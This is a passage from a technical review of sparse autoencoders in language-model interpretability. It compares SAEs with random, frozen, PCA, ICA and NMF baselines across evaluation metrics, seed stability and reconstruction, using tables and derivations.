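| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the write directions makes the SAE a very poor description of the model, but it doesn't change either probing score or the automated interpretation score. All three scores depend only on when latents activate, which the read directions and thresholds determine. They are therefore not evidence that the write directions are the model's features, which is a large part of the recovery claim. The random SAE also sets a high baseline. Its probing score of 0.744, seen alone, might be mistaken for that of a mediocre but real SAE.

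Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR and using sae-probes, which did best overall, probably because it has more tasks and trains its probes more carefully. Most of the evidence comes from one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and one artificial generator.

### Recovering features that the experimenters know

Only artificial data allows a direct test of recovery, because the experimenters know the features. Korznikov and colleagues ran two such tests. In the harder one, described in the previous section, feature frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000, and three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of the features. In the easier one, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, and the designs differed even more. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained at least two thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK,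 only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents, which leaves training fewer alternative dictionaries that reconstruct equally well. This result reflects the circularity described in the first section, because the data contained an average of 20 active features and the SAE whose assumptions came closest to this did best.

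The 7 to 9% figure makes the failure in the harder version look somewhat worse than it was, since it counts a common feature and a very rare one equally. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. If so, the most common share $q$ of the features accounts for about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3\,q}$$

of all feature activity, which is 55% when $q$ is 0.08. The SAEs found the common features almost exclusively, so they captured about half of what was going on in the data. They still missed nearly all of the long tail, which is where much of the interest in large dictionaries lies.

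The data also had unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. Twenty random directions in 100 dimensions interfere so much that estimating a feature's strength by projection gives an error about half as large as the typical strength. With almost 3,200 absent features, dozens would give readings as strong as those of the 20 that are present. No simple encoder could reliably tell which features were present, which may be why all four designs stopped at the same explained variance even though TopK had found five times as many features as the others. In the experiments on Gemma described below, the SAEs use one active latent for every 14 dimensions instead of one for every five. Nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma, so the artificial data may or may not be harder to decompose.

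Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. For each true feature, they took the cosine with the nearest latent, then averaged over the features. With 20 active latents, TopK reached 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31, while explained variance ranged from 77 to 90%. The methods ranked in much the same order as before. More active latents helped. With 100, TopK reached 0.83, though none of the others exceeded 0.5.

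These tests are evidence that good reconstruction does not imply recovery of the underlying features. They are not evidence for or against the superposition claim, because the experimenters built superposition into the data. On real activations, TopK's advantage disappeared. SAEs with random parts came about as close to a trained TopK SAE as they did to trained SAEs of the other designs.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

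For the real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. That gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared each SAE with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder is the baseline described earlier, with random write directions that never change.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random read directions. Training can still change the thresholds and the write directions.
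- The soft-frozen decoder can move its write directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The random directions came from either a uniform distribution or one with the same covariance as the real activations. The frozen decoder did best with the second kind, which is the version the paper features. That version therefore uses some information about the data, because its directions favor the parts of the space where activations vary most.

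The paper's headline result is that the baselines match trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and RAVEL figures come from different baselines, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen one. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. Each baseline uses the starting directions from the paper's main comparisons.

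| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, against 15% for the trained SAE, and its RAVEL score is not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. The soft-frozen decoder ties with the trained SAE on RAVEL but does worse than the frozen decoder at probing. The frozen decoder's gap in probing accuracy is 0.03 with one latent, which is about the size of the noise, and 0.05 with five latents, which is well beyond the 0.012 threshold from Chanin's audit.

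Chanin's shuffling test also makes the frozen decoder's good probing scores less surprising. Probing ignores write directions, and the frozen decoder's encoder is still trained, so scoring close to the trained SAE mainly shows that an encoder can learn useful detectors while its decoder is random. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for probing and automated interpretation, and it does clearly worse on both. Its probing score with five latents is 0.731, close to the 0.744 that Chanin found for random weights, while the trained SAEs in the two studies reach 0.849 and 0.858. On automated interpretation, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

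Statistical tests in the revised paper support the same reading. Across the three layers, two designs and five baseline variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The RAVEL results outside layer 12 are hard to use because every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The gaps in probing were wider at layer 19, where a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 and its best baseline scored 0.736.

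That leaves the soft-frozen decoder, which has the strongest claim to a match. Korznikov and colleagues show that a given feature direction has almost no chance of lying within reach of any of its latents: the probability is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that it succeeds by making tiny adjustments to random directions. However, a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, and in a space with 2,304 dimensions that leaves a lot of freedom. Any write direction $w$ at the edge of its allowed region has the form

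$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose $v$ freely, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one.

Stricter limits support this description. When Korznikov and colleagues required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the RAVEL score fell to 0.681. The trained SAE scored 0.720, and a decoder frozen at uniform random directions scored 0.562. A small learned component is therefore enough to recover about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

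The soft-frozen result still counts against the recovery claim, or at least against one argument for it. Its latents must stay at least roughly 50 degrees away from most features, yet people can edit facts through them as cleanly as through a trained SAE's latents at layer 12. A good RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that individual latents point along the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the results support that more modest conclusion. The baselines don't directly test usefulness, since a tool with half-random directions that edits facts equally well is equally useful for that purpose. They are relevant to the case for superposition, because a dictionary with 32 times as many random directions as dimensions explains more than half of the variance with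 160 latents active. Moderately good sparse reconstruction therefore needs no special set of directions.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

One can also randomize the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia models, a public family ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and several random counterparts. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either everywhere or everywhere except the token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same token had a different vector every time.

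They scored 100 latents from each SAE with a form of automated interpretation called fuzzing. A language model reads a latent's description and some texts with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control's scores stayed close to chance. The random version's reconstruction measures were also much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated interpretation could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

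The likely explanation is that many of the latents just detect tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, so latents mostly responded to one token or a handful. A latent that activates only on the word "often" is easy to describe, so it gets an excellent score.

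The dictionary sizes may also help explain why the gap narrows in larger models. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs had 64 latents per dimension. The smallest model therefore had about 33,000 latents, fewer than one per token, while the largest had about 262,000. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents become more specific as SAEs grow, and therefore easier to classify.

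A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE latents cannot be learned features, but they still get good scores. High average scores are therefore poor evidence for the recovery claim, that an SAE has found what a trained model learned. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more from trained models than from random ones, and their measure of token spread suggests that they do.

The implication for superposition is less obvious. A random model gives each of its 50,000 tokens a vector in at most 4,096 dimensions, so by the usual definition it stores more features than it has dimensions before any training. An SAE that finds a latent for each token would be right about superposition in that sense. But the superposition comes from the vocabulary, and it is no evidence that the model learned to pack extra concepts into its layers. Later layers would preserve it, at least in part.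 If activations have the form $x = Dz$, with $z$ sparse and $D$ the matrix of feature directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which has the same sparse $z$ and new directions $WD$.

Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can create apparent sparsity. They passed two kinds of artificial input, one built from sparse features and one of Gaussian noise, through a small random ReLU network. Before the network, SAEs could reconstruct the sparse input with much less activity than the noise. Afterwards, the two were almost equally easy to reconstruct. So an SAE can do well on activations whose source contained no sparse features. They leave open whether sparsity preserved from the input or sparsity created by the network matters more in real random models.

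The study covers one family of models and a small sample of latents from each SAE. A repeat with ten times as much training data for the SAEs gave similar results. The study does not test whether the latents affect a model's output as their descriptions would predict, and this would be hard to test on a random model because it produces no sensible output.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own features, it should find them again when retrained from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets their initial weights.

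The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the read directions and once on the write directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less. By this measure, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of 131,072 were shared on Llama 3 8B.

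Many of the latents that the two runs did not share had good descriptions, though shared latents had better ones on average. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to short groups of letters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

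Paulo and Belrose's data rule out the simplest version of the innocent explanation mentioned earlier, that each run finds a different sample of the model's features. Suppose that every run picked its latents at random from one large pool of equally findable features. If 42% of latents reappear in any one other run, the share that appears in none of eight others should be

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

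or just over 1%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. The share fell slowly as they added runs, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero. So either some features are far harder to find than others, or many latents are one-off products of a particular run. The experiment can't tell these apart.

How much the SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. On the artificial data, however, TopK recovered the most features. A design can therefore be good at finding the right dictionary when the data fits its assumptions exactly and still be unstable on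 a real model. A stable method can also be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations and used the largest run as the reference. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million activations and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction and one-latent probing were already close to the reference at 5 million, and the smaller runs often scored higher on automated interpretation. Two SAEs can therefore have almost no latents in common and still perform similarly on standard tests, which is a further reason not to take those tests as evidence of recovery.

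Ghosh and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs would agree. Both must minimize the same objective, with enough data to estimate it accurately, and training must come close to the best solution. All the best solutions must also contain the same features, apart from their order. If these conditions hold, both SAEs end up near the same dictionary, and so near each other. If SAEs persistently disagree, at least one condition fails. If training falls short, better optimization might bring the runs together. If many dictionaries are equally good, better optimization will not fix the disagreement, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the model's own.

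Paulo and Belrose lean towards a version of the second view, and suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features the model uses. This would weaken the recovery claim but not the usefulness claim. For the superposition claim, it means researchers cannot estimate the number of features by pooling readable latents from several runs, because the total keeps growing with every new seed.

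There is some evidence that runs with different seeds find the same subspaces and differ only in how they divide them. In a summary of related work, Ghosh and colleagues report a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear from run to run. The circle from the previous section is too simple to produce this result. With four or more evenly spaced latents, every latent in one run would lie within 45 degrees of one in the other, and the pair would count as shared. The ambiguity would need subspaces with more than two dimensions. If this account is right, the part of an SAE that survives retraining is a set of subspaces, and principal component analysis also returns subspaces.

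## Principal and independent component analysis

PCA gives the same components every time it runs on the same activations, apart from their signs and any ties in variance, so it avoids the instability of SAEs. ICA, like PCA, finds at most one component per dimension, but it also indirectly rewards sparsity. If ICA beats PCA on a task, sparsity probably helps with that task. If an SAE then beats ICA, its extra directions may also be helping.

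### How PCA and ICA choose directions

PCA's perpendicular directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along its direction. Keeping the first $k$ components leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Fixed PCA uses the same $k$ components for every token. Adaptive PCA keeps the $k$ components with the largest squared values on each token. Because the directions are perpendicular, no other choice of $k$ components gives a smaller error. Adaptive PCA is a sparse code with an L0 of $k$, but its directions are still those of greatest variance.

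ICA looks for components that are statistically independent, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) lists it among the methods of sparse dictionary learning. The usual algorithm, FastICA, has three steps:

1. Center the activations by subtracting their mean.
2. Whiten them by multiplying by a matrix $K$ that removes all correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1.
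3. Find the rotation $W$ that makes each coordinate of $s = WK(x - \bar{x})$ as unlike a Gaussian as possible.

After the second step all directions have equal variance, so variance can no longer distinguish them. The third step works because a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a Gaussian, so a direction that mixes several features usually looks more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. The objective is

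$$\max_{WW^\top = I} \; \sum_j \Big( \mathbb{E}[G(s_j)] - \mathbb{E}[G(g)] \Big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, the most thorough test of ICA on language models discussed here, write the objective more simply as a maximum of the average of $G(s_j)$. Read literally, that would be wrong for sparse features, since a value that is usually near zero has a lower average $\log\cosh$ than a Gaussian of the same variance. The distance from the Gaussian value is what matters.

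Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores two independent features of equal variance, without superposition, in directions 60 degrees apart. PCA puts its first axis halfway between the features and its second perpendicular to the first, so neither axis matches a feature. Whitening stretches the plane until the two feature directions are perpendicular, and ICA can then find both, as long as the features are not Gaussian. ICA also fails if the layer stores three features 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example. Whitening then only rescales the plane, and ICA's axes must be perpendicular after whitening, so at most one of them can lie along a feature.

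ICA's link to sparsity is easiest to see with a feature that is either on or off. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it is zero for a Gaussian. If the feature is on for a share $p$ of tokens, its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - 6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

A binary feature that is on for 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95. The value is about zero for a feature that is on for 21% of tokens and −2 at 50%, which also counts as non-Gaussian. ICA's preference for non-Gaussian components therefore matches a preference for sparse ones only when features are rare, as the superposition hypothesis assumes.

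### The baselines of 2023

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and individual activation dimensions. They used the six layers of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, and gave the SAEs two latents per dimension. They scored 150 directions from each method by automated interpretation, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

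SAEs scored far higher than every baseline in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA scored about the same as the SAEs in layer 4, and in the last layer the SAEs were barely ahead. Individual dimensions did no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that automated interpretation may work less well in late layers, where a direction's effect on the output often explains it better than the text that activates it.

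They also trained dictionaries of different sizes, down to half as many latents as dimensions. The small dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, but their latents were about as interpretable as those of the large ones. The advantage in interpretability therefore did not depend on having more latents than dimensions. This makes it poor evidence for superposition, though it does suggest that sparsity matters, since the small dictionaries were still sparse.

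A second experiment supports the role of sparsity. The researchers edited a model's activations to change the name it gives in the sentence-completion task mentioned earlier. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE latents achieved a given change with fewer and smaller edits than principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. With enough components, however, PCA reproduced the target output exactly, while the SAEs' reconstruction error always left a gap. The experiment did not include ICA.

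ICA was the best of the baselines, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to its search for non-Gaussian directions. Across their SAEs, latents with heavier-tailed activations had somewhat higher interpretability scores, but the correlation between kurtosis and score was weak (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table).

The ICA baseline was weaker than it could have been. It used about 4 million activations from each layer because the algorithm converged slowly. One of the researchers, commenting under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the forum post that announced the paper, said they had found no working GPU version. They had used scikit-learn's standard version instead, with 10 to 50 times less data than the SAEs received. The researcher thought a better ICA might beat their baseline, but said ICA could not learn rare features because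 it cannot be overcomplete. Liu and Han later made the same criticism of the implementation.

The PCA baseline may also have been unfair. An earlier post on the project, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, explains that the researchers scored the first 40 to 150 directions of each method. SAE directions have no meaningful order, but the first PCA directions are the ones with the most variance, and in many models a few unusual tokens determine these directions.

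### Massive activations

Massive activations are the few enormous values that can put most of a layer's variance along the first principal component (PC1). Early layers write them at a few token positions, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. Even in Gemma-2-9B, the least affected of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 held about 70% of the variance in the middle layer.

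If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

Any reasonable method reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all the error comes from the variance outside PC1. That error is a small part of the total variance when $w_1$, PC1's share of the variance, is close to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, $w_1$ is 0.967. PC1 and the next 64 principal components together explain about 97.7% of the variance, and an SAE with 64 active latents explains about 99.2%, so the methods look almost equal. Outside PC1, however, PCA misses 69% of the variance and the SAE misses 25%.

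Massive activations also make an SAE's latents differ between training runs. The SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one latent pointing along it, or with several latents that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. A TopK SAE has the same loss either way as long as it stays within its limit on active latents, so each run settles on a different set. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partly aligned with PC1. PCA represents the same signal with one number, along a direction that does not change between runs.

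The latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 look very important because removing one breaks the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. When the SAEs were trained without PC1, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. But across the whole dictionary, the share with a match stayed between 44 and 68% with or without PC1. Massive activations therefore explain much of the instability among the most influential latents, but little of the general instability described in the previous section.

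Dropping the first token of each text is a simpler remedy that doesn't always work. It cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

To compare PCA with SAEs fairly, Delisle and Tan measured only the variance outside PC1 and gave each method 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the 64 components after PC1, and adaptive PCA used the 64 with the largest coefficients on each token. The SAEs were TopK, with four latents per dimension. The table gives unexplained variance outside PC1 for four of the nine models. Its last column is for SAEs trained with PC1 removed.

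| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

SAEs perform clearly better in every model. On Gemma, choosing different components for each token cuts PCA's error by about 0.10, and switching from that to the SAE cuts it by another 0.22. The scores come from one SAE seed. They also come from activations the SAE had trained on, but this matters little because the standard SAEs' error is almost unchanged on new text, at about 0.21 for Gemma and 0.26 for Llama.

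Equal numbers of coefficients do not mean equal amounts of information, though. By the description-length formula given earlier, a sparse code also needs bits to name its active components, which fixed PCA does not. Suppose again that each value takes 7 bits, plus a sign bit for PCA. Gemma's SAE has 9,216 latents, so it needs

$$64\,(7 + \log_2 9216) \approx 1{,}291 \text{ bits}$$

per token. Adaptive PCA chooses among 2,303 components and needs about 1,227 bits, while fixed PCA needs only 512.

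With 1,291 bits, adaptive PCA could use 67 coefficients instead of 64. Each of the extra three can explain no more variance than the average of the first 64, so the error on Gemma would still be at least about 0.40. The SAE's lead would be at least 0.19, compared with 0.22 before. On Llama, the SAE has 16,384 latents and needs 1,344 bits. Adaptive PCA could also use 67 coefficients with that many bits, and the SAE's lead would be at least 0.32, compared with 0.34 before.

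The bits needed to name the SAE's active latents matter much more in the comparison with fixed PCA, which could use 161 components on Gemma and 168 on Llama for the same number of bits. If the variance of successive components falls off as a power law that fits the scores at 64 components, fixed PCA's error would drop to about 0.40 on Gemma and 0.58 on Llama. The SAE's lead would shrink from 0.32 to about 0.19 on Gemma, and from 0.45 to about 0.34 on Llama. This estimate favors PCA, because sending the 64 names as an unordered set would save the SAE about 296 bits. These calculations leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, and the SAE's dictionary is four times as large as PCA's.

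The SAE does reconstruct better than adaptive PCA, but the comparison does not show how much of that advantage comes from extra directions, because adaptive PCA lacks both extra directions and directions chosen for sparsity. Another of Delisle and Tan's experiments offers a hint. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, with two, four and eight latents per dimension, and the error outside PC1 was 0.176, 0.149 and 0.131 respectively. If the trend continued for one more halving, an SAE with as many latents as dimensions would leave an error of 0.21 or 0.22, compared with 0.36 for adaptive PCA. On this extrapolation, the SAE would get most of its lead over PCA from choosing directions that suit a sparse code, and a smaller part from having more of them. ICA would be a useful fourth column in the table because it also chooses its directions for something like sparsity but never has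 more of them than dimensions.

### A better ICA

Liu and Han tried to make ICA work properly on language models. They fitted it to one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and to the models' token embeddings. By comparison, each SAE in the Gemma Scope collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

FastICA often fails on raw activations. It repeats its third step until the directions stop moving, and the standard rule rejects the whole fit if even one direction is still unsettled. Massive activations make this worse, because a few huge values distort the whitening. Liu and Han made three changes:

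- Row normalization divides each activation by its own length before centering, which removes the outliers but also discards information about length.
- A softer stopping rule accepts a fit once 95% of the directions have settled, and flags the rest as unstable.
- If a layer still fails, the software halves the number of components and tries again.

Row normalization raised the number of successful fits on GPT-2's 12 layers from two to eight, and adding the softer rule raised it to ten. Some layers ended up with far fewer components than dimensions.

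The ICA directions were much less Gaussian than random ones, as expected, since ICA optimizes for non-Gaussianity. SAE write directions were also well above random in non-Gaussianity, although SAE training does not reward it. SAEs and ICA may therefore be finding some of the same structure.

An annotator examined 50 random components from each model and labeled 142 of the 150, with high confidence in 127 cases. A second annotator tested those 127 labels on new prompts and found 121 well supported and six partly supported. These figures would be more informative if SAE latents or random directions had gone through the same process. The second annotator could also see the first one's labels. Sixty-five of the components respond mainly to a particular word or surface form, such as "after" or words beginning with B. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on models with random weights also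 produce many token detectors, so easy labels of this kind are weak evidence that a method has found something the model learned.

Other components are more abstract. One in GPT-2 responds to the language of video games, and one in Gemma responds when the text refers back to one of two recently mentioned alternatives. The components also add detail to the "king" and "queen" example from the first section. In Qwen's embeddings, both words activate a component labeled "Royal", but only "queen" has "Woman, Female" among its strongest components, so the two words do not differ by a single symmetrical gender direction.

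Liu and Han then ran two of the SAEBench tests. ICA values can be negative, so they split each component into a positive half and a negative half to match the format of SAE latents.

In sparse probing, ICA performed about as well as public SAEs on all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On layer 12 of Gemma, it beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to small dictionaries. PCA and ICA have the same limit on the number of directions, so overcompleteness can't explain ICA's lead over PCA. Because ICA nearly matched the SAEs, extra directions seem to add little on this test.

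In targeted probe perturbation, ICA did better than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of components. The SAEs caught up as the number grew, and sometimes overtook it. Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's smaller set of components, since each removal takes out a larger share of the set and removing many damages unrelated concepts. Splitting could also contribute to ICA's early lead. If an SAE spreads "world news" over ten narrow latents and ICA puts it in one component, a single removal has more effect with ICA. Both explanations concern how finely a method divides a concept, and neither requires ICA's components to be closer to the model's own features.

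ICA and the SAEs did not find the same directions. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE write direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Most of the similarities were moderate. Among the 50 annotated components from Gemma, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of about 0.43. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.08 with the nearest of 16,000 other random directions, so the typical match is far better than chance, though the worst is not. Few of the matches would pass the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used when comparing SAEs from different seeds. In the Qwen sample, the highest similarity was 0.68, so none would pass.

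The methods also behave differently over a sentence. In one about a visit to a bank, the SAE latents mostly spiked on single tokens, while an ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first look at a model before training an SAE, and the results support that use. But they cast some doubt on the recovery claim. If two methods score about the same but find mostly different directions, the score cannot show which directions the model uses, and possibly neither set is right.

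### Broad concepts and rare features

Chanin's audit found enough noise in sparse probing that methods scoring "about level" could differ modestly in either direction. Targeted probe perturbation did even worse in the audit, and Liu and Han cite that finding when they advise against relying on that test alone. I would put little weight on ICA's win at small budgets or its loss at large ones.

The choice of concepts matters more for testing the effect of superposition. Liu and Han used SAEBench's eight probing datasets, which cover broad categories such as news topics. These concepts are common, and ICA has enough components to give each its own direction. If superposition gives SAEs an advantage, that advantage should appear with concepts that are rare, or too numerous for each to have its own direction.

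There are two reasons to expect ICA to do badly on rare features. One is the limit on the number of components. The other is that rare features barely affect the quantity it optimizes. Suppose that a feature has strength $a$ when it is on, and that all the other features add roughly Gaussian interference of standard deviation $\sigma$ along the same direction. When $p$ is small, the excess kurtosis is approximately

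$$\kappa \approx \frac{p\,a^4}{(p\,a^2 + \sigma^2)^2}$$

A feature ten times as strong as the interference has a kurtosis of about 25 if it is on for 1% of tokens, but only 0.1 if it is on for one token in 100,000. The rarer feature's direction is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian one, and Liu and Han's sample of a million activations would contain only about ten examples of it. More data would provide more examples but would not raise the kurtosis.

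SAEs might also miss rare features. On artificial data, the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained found almost only the common ones. A probing benchmark of rare concepts would therefore be a real test of both methods, and SAEs could do worse.

Even if SAEs did better on rare concepts, that would not settle the superposition claim unless the test covered enough of them. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a layer could represent up to 2,304 concepts in their own directions without superposition. The larger collection that Chanin recommends, sae-probes, has only 113 datasets.

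## Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), like an SAE, allows only zero or positive component values, whereas PCA and ICA also allow negative ones. Researchers usually give NMF far fewer components than the layer has dimensions. If a small factorization does as well as an SAE on some task, that task does not need a large dictionary.

### How the factorization works

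Put the activations for $T$ tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, one for each dimension. NMF looks for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Z \ge 0, \quad Y \ge 0$$

Each of the $r$ columns of $Z$ is a component, a pattern over the dimensions. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of every component in one token. Because no entry of $Z$ or $Y$ is negative, components can add but never cancel, so they tend to look like parts of a whole. On images of faces, for example, NMF finds eyes and noses.

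Plain NMF cannot represent negative activations, because the product of two non-negative matrices is non-negative. The closest it can get to a negative entry $-a$ of $A$ is 0, which adds $a^2$ to the squared error. ReLU activations are never negative, but most current language models use activation functions that allow negative values. Researchers can first transform the activations to remove the negative values, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure of the activations.

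Semi-NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan proposed in 2010, keeps $Y$ non-negative but lets $Z$ have either sign. It alternates between two steps:

1. Hold $Y$ fixed and find the best $Z$ by least squares, $Z \leftarrow AY^\top (YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where a small $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.
2. Hold $Z$ fixed and multiply every entry of $Y$ by a correction factor:

$$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{[Z^\top A]_+ + [Z^\top Z]_-\,Y}{[Z^\top A]_- + [Z^\top Z]_+\,Y}}$$

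Here $[X]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, $[X]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and the division, square root and product $\odot$ work entry by entry. The correction factors are never negative, so $Y$ stays non-negative. Any entry of $Y$ that starts at zero stays zero.

### A small example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and we record three tokens:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

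The best plain NMF with two components replaces the −1 in $A$ with 0. The squared error is only 1, compared with a sum of squared entries of 10 in $A$, but the replacement makes the first and third tokens identical.

For semi-NMF, take a starting guess for $Y$ and apply the first step with $\lambda = 0$:

$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Z \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -0.78 & 1.11 \end{pmatrix}$$

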